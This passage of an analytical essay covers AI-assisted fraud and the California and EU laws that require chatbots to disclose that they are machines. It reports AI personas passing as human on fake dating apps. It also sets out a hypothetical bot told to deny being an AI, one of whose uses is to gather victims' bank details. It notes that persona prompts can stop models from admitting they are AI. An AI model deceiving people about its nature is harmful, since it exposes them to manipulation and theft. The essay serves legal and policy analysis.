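Many frauds work without a machine that can pass as human. A threatening message about unpaid tax, for example, doesn't need a long conversation. Romance scams were already a huge business with human workers, many of them victims of trafficking. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that "we just had to copy and paste" scripted lines. An AI can also influence people who know it is an AI, as it did the British participants who had been told.

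In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) take seriously the possibility that language models will add little. Advertisers and political campaigns have spent a long time refining their methods, and models may not improve on the best human messages. AI-written arguments on opposite sides might also cancel each other out. That last point is more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a fraud victim rarely has someone equally persistent arguing against sending the money.

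Simple bots may also have very little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that either appeared human or were openly bots. The awards did not make people more active. The researchers caution that users may be less resistant to schemes that simulate human conversation.

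Most of the fraud cases reported in 2026 involve people using AI as a tool. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, Associated Press, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar who posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. Using software built with American AI models, he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift and targeted some 50,000 in a month. His victims were talking to a person, as they believed, but they were wrong about almost everything else. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, 2026) reports that a $9 million dating scheme, which three defendants admitted to, used AI-driven video, but this does not establish that AI also held the conversations.

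A case that Anthropic uncovered comes closer to what the argument predicts. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, scammers set up fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. The 25,000 figure counts everyone the personas reached, not only those who lost money or never suspected anything. Still, people generally join a dating app to meet other people, so the scheme probably depended on users taking the personas for human.

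## Laws that require a machine to say it is one

California and the European Union both impose a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Neither provides for the prison terms that Dennett wanted for makers of counterfeit people. Whether California's main law applies depends on the bot operator's purpose, while the EU's depends on whether people might not realise they are talking to an AI.

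### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (SB 1001, 2018) has applied since July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The account doesn't have to look human, so one that posts automatic earthquake alerts also counts.

California's bot law applies only when someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must do this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication. The deception must also be meant to prompt a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.

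The condition about content narrows the law a great deal. A bot that poses as a human shopper and describes a jacket accurately misleads people about what it is, but arguably not about the content of its message. SB 1001 therefore forbids a bot from passing as human only when it does so to tell some other lie that serves a sale or a vote.

Under SB 1001, a person who uses a bot is not liable if they disclose that the account is a bot, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. The law puts no duty on the social networks, web hosts and internet providers that carry the bots, so only the person using the bot is responsible, and that person may be anonymous.

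California's SB 1001 does not specify who can enforce it. The trial lawyers' association ABTL (2019) pointed out that it also does not specify whether someone misled by a bot can sue, or what they could recover. In *People v. Robots*, Stricke (2020) proposed using California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of fraudulent deceit instead, and expected such cases to succeed mostly against commercial bots. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. There seems to be no well-known case of anyone enforcing SB 1001 in the seven years since it took effect, perhaps partly because enforcement requires finding the bot's owner and proving what the owner intended.

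### The attempt to cover every purpose

In February 2025 Lori Wilson, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 410 to rewrite the 2018 law. An early version would have required every bot, whatever its purpose, to identify itself before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked whether it was a bot, and not mislead people about it. Amendments narrowed the bill. In the last version, which the archive AGORA reproduces as *California AB 410* (2025), the duties apply to accounts and applications that run almost entirely on generative AI and that a reasonable person "could believe is a human being". Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

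The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, used the Turing test to explain why the old law was no longer enough. It introduced the test as a way to find out whether a machine has human-level intelligence, and remarked that five years earlier the idea of a chatbot passing would have been absurd. But the committee drew no conclusion about intelligence. It argued that people can't easily identify many bots, and that the law should therefore require a notice. (Its summary of existing law describes a bot as an account designed to mimic a person's, a condition that is not in SB 1001.)

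AB 410 evidently died after the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a Senate committee held the bill on 29 August 2025 and lists no later action. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the legislative session ended a year later, and the official summary of a chatbot law signed in September 2026 still describes the narrow 2018 rule as existing law.

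California has instead passed separate rules for particular kinds of chatbot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The law excludes bots used only for customer service and voice assistants that don't form relationships. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

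GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text of the September law, which covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not represent such a chatbot as human at all, and they must add a notice if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out another law, which requires operators from July 2027 to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from telling a child that they are human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. This also addresses the false belief that the chatbot cares, which a notice may not correct.

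### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of intent, and isn't limited to sales or elections. It requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they learn, clearly and by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, has other duties under Article 50, such as labelling deepfakes. A company that builds a chatbot for its own customers is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for the notice.

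The article has two exceptions. No notice is needed where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would plainly see that the system is an AI. Nor is it needed for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, such as an undercover AI agent, though this exception doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

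In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission reads the obviousness exception narrowly, limiting it to cases where "there is almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when it writes to them. Under this reading, the exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a character in a single-player game where no other human could be taking part, but not a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a human's. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

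The European Commission reads the law as placing a further duty on providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Duplex, the Google phone assistant in Pasquale's example, would have to disclose both. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

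AI systems made solely for scientific research are also exempt. The European Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which amounts to a Turing test by voice. The exemption avoids the problem that Walsh's proposed law would have caused for such tests. The duty to disclose applies again if the researchers also use the system for another purpose. Research ethics rules apply in either case, so the exemption would not answer complaints like those Reddit users made about the undisclosed accounts on their forum.

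### Turing's question in legal form

Like Turing's game, all of these rules except SB 1001 depend on whether people would take a machine for a human, though their thresholds differ. A court could apply them without deciding whether the machine thinks.

| Rule | When a notice is necessary |
|---|---|
| SB 243 (companion chatbots) | A reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking the chatbot is human |
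| AB 1609 (large firms' service chatbots) | A reasonable person "is likely to be misled" |
| AB 410 (never enacted) | A reasonable person "could believe" the bot is human |
| Article 50(1) of the AI Act | Always, unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the system is an AI |

Suppose a bot fools three people in ten. AB 410 would have covered it, because a reasonable person could believe that it is human. Arguing that a reasonable person would be misled is much harder, because most people are not. Article 50(1) requires a notice for this bot, because three mistakes in ten show far more than "almost no doubt".

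A machine can therefore fail the Turing test and still be covered by Europe's requirement to tell people they are dealing with a machine. GPT-4o clearly failed in Jones and Bergen's experiment, but it won 21% of its games, too many for it to count as obviously a machine. ELIZA won slightly more often, but it probably falls outside Article 50 because the European Commission does not count simple rule-based responders as AI systems. An online account run by ELIZA would still be a bot under SB 1001.

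Passing the Turing test doesn't settle the legal question either, because the legal standards consider context, which Turing's game removes. Someone who opens an app advertised as an AI companion knows a machine is replying, even if its replies would always pass the test. A court might well find that a reasonable user of that app would not be misled. A machine's style can also give it away, as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. On a dating site, context instead helps a persona bot pass as human, because users expect to find people there.

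The legal tests also use an imagined judge rather than real ones, as Turing's game does. Real judges vary. LLaMa, for example, beat chance with online workers but not with students. The European Commission tells providers to consider the average member of the audience likely to meet the system, and to expect less of that person where the audience includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities. A provider who wanted to rely on the obviousness exception could run something like a Turing test on such an audience, without warning them that they might be talking to a machine, since ordinary users get no such warning. The provider would have to show that hardly anyone mistook the system for a person. An error rate just under 50% would be useless, and an unclear result would count against the provider, who has to demonstrate obviousness.

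### One bot, three uses

A small company could build a bot like the persona-prompted witnesses in Jones and Bergen's experiment, give it an ordinary-looking social media account with no notice that it is a bot, and instruct it to deny being an AI. The bot could talk to people in both California and the EU.

If the bot only makes idle conversation, SB 1001 does not apply, since nobody is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. SB 243 might apply if the bot keeps up relationships with its users and the company counts as the operator of a companion platform. Article 50(1) requires a notice from the first message, even if the conversation is harmless, because the bot interacts directly with people and it is not obvious that they are talking to a machine.

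Now the company has the bot recommend a skin cream. If the bot claims that the cream cleared up its own acne, it is lying about the product to sell it, and SB 1001 very probably applies. If it gives only the correct price and ingredients, the company can argue that it deceived nobody about the content. AB 1609 would not require such deception, but it would not cover a company this small. In the EU, the missing notice is a breach whether or not the claims about the cream are true, and if the bot acts as an agent for the manufacturer, it should disclose that too. False claims would also break EU consumer law.

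In the third use, the bot befriends people and collects their dates of birth and bank details, which the company will use to empty their accounts. This harm is the worst of the three, but SB 1001 probably does not apply, because stealing from an account is not a purchase or sale of goods or services. Of the three targets Bergen mentioned (social security numbers, votes and sales), SB 1001 covers only the last two. Stricke lists the theft of personal data among the ways bot owners can exploit people who mistake a bot for a human. Ordinary fraud law would still apply. Article 50(1) would again require a notice, although the company is unlikely to give one.

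The EU rule also has gaps. It defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service under their own name, so a fraudster using an invented identity could argue that they are not one, although a court would be reluctant to reward the concealment. If the fraudster used a finished chatbot from an AI company, that company must ensure that people are told they are talking to an AI, whoever is using the system. But Article 50 applies to systems, not the underlying models, and the European Commission only encourages companies that supply a model alone to build disclosure into it. A persona prompt can then stop the model from disclosing that it is an AI, as happened in the experiments on models' willingness to admit it.

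The law also leaves a gap when a person sends the AI's messages. The duty covers direct interaction, and the European Commission excludes cases where a person uses AI as a tool for writing to someone else. The possibility of human review does not exempt a system, but a worker who checks and sends each reply is the one having the conversation. For that reason, the chats that Koorimannil, a trafficked man, had with his victims using AI software would probably fall outside Article 50(1).

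### Criminals, anonymity and ignored notices

Fraudsters will not label their bots, even if the law requires it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted this when it examined AB 410, but argued that notices from honest operators would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. That might happen, but people who are used to seeing labels on bots may also be quicker to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a human.

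The duty is still worth having for two better reasons. First, it applies to the companies whose products fraudsters use. If those companies made their systems disclose that they are AI whatever the persona prompt said, a fraudster would have to use another system. Many could, because although Article 50 covers open-source systems, someone who downloads one can alter it. Second, a missing notice is easier to prove than fraud, since a chat log might be enough and no victim has to have lost money. SB 1001 loses most of this advantage because it requires proof of the owner's intent.

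Critics of AB 410 also raised the objection about anonymous speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring every bot to identify itself served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, stressed that whistleblowers rely on anonymity and may one day rely on bots. It wanted the law to stay focused on malicious uses.

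The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the First Amendment protects the speech of human beings. A bot that delivers pre-written answers conveys its programmer's words, but nobody chooses the exact words that a generative model produces, so the link to a human speaker is weaker. The committee conceded that people sometimes shape a model's output carefully enough to express their own views, and that those cases would be harder. It also replied that a disclosure rule leaves the bot free to discuss anything, and that courts routinely uphold such rules.

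The second reply is stronger because it doesn't require deciding whose speech a model's output is. A label also reveals only that a machine is posting, and a whistleblower could put one on a bot without giving a name. Enforcement may threaten anonymity more than the label does, since somebody has to find out who runs an unlabelled account, and a person wrongly reported as a bot might have to identify themselves to prove they are human. The EU's guidelines go further for AI agents. Read literally, they would prevent an agent from passing on an anonymous tip, because it must disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

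Even honest notices may achieve little if people stop seeing them. The European Commission calls this problem "banner blindness" and doesn't ask for a warning on every message. One prominent notice at the start will usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" will not. Reminders are likely to be necessary where the risk is greater, as with AI companions, financial advice or vulnerable users. This compromise seems sensible, but it is a judgement about design, and the experiments that found labels had little effect on persuasion didn't test reminders during a long relationship.

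The European Commission also says that a system must disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. California's AB 410 would also have required truthful answers. An answer is harder to overlook than a banner because it comes when the person wants to know, but it doesn't help people who never think to ask.
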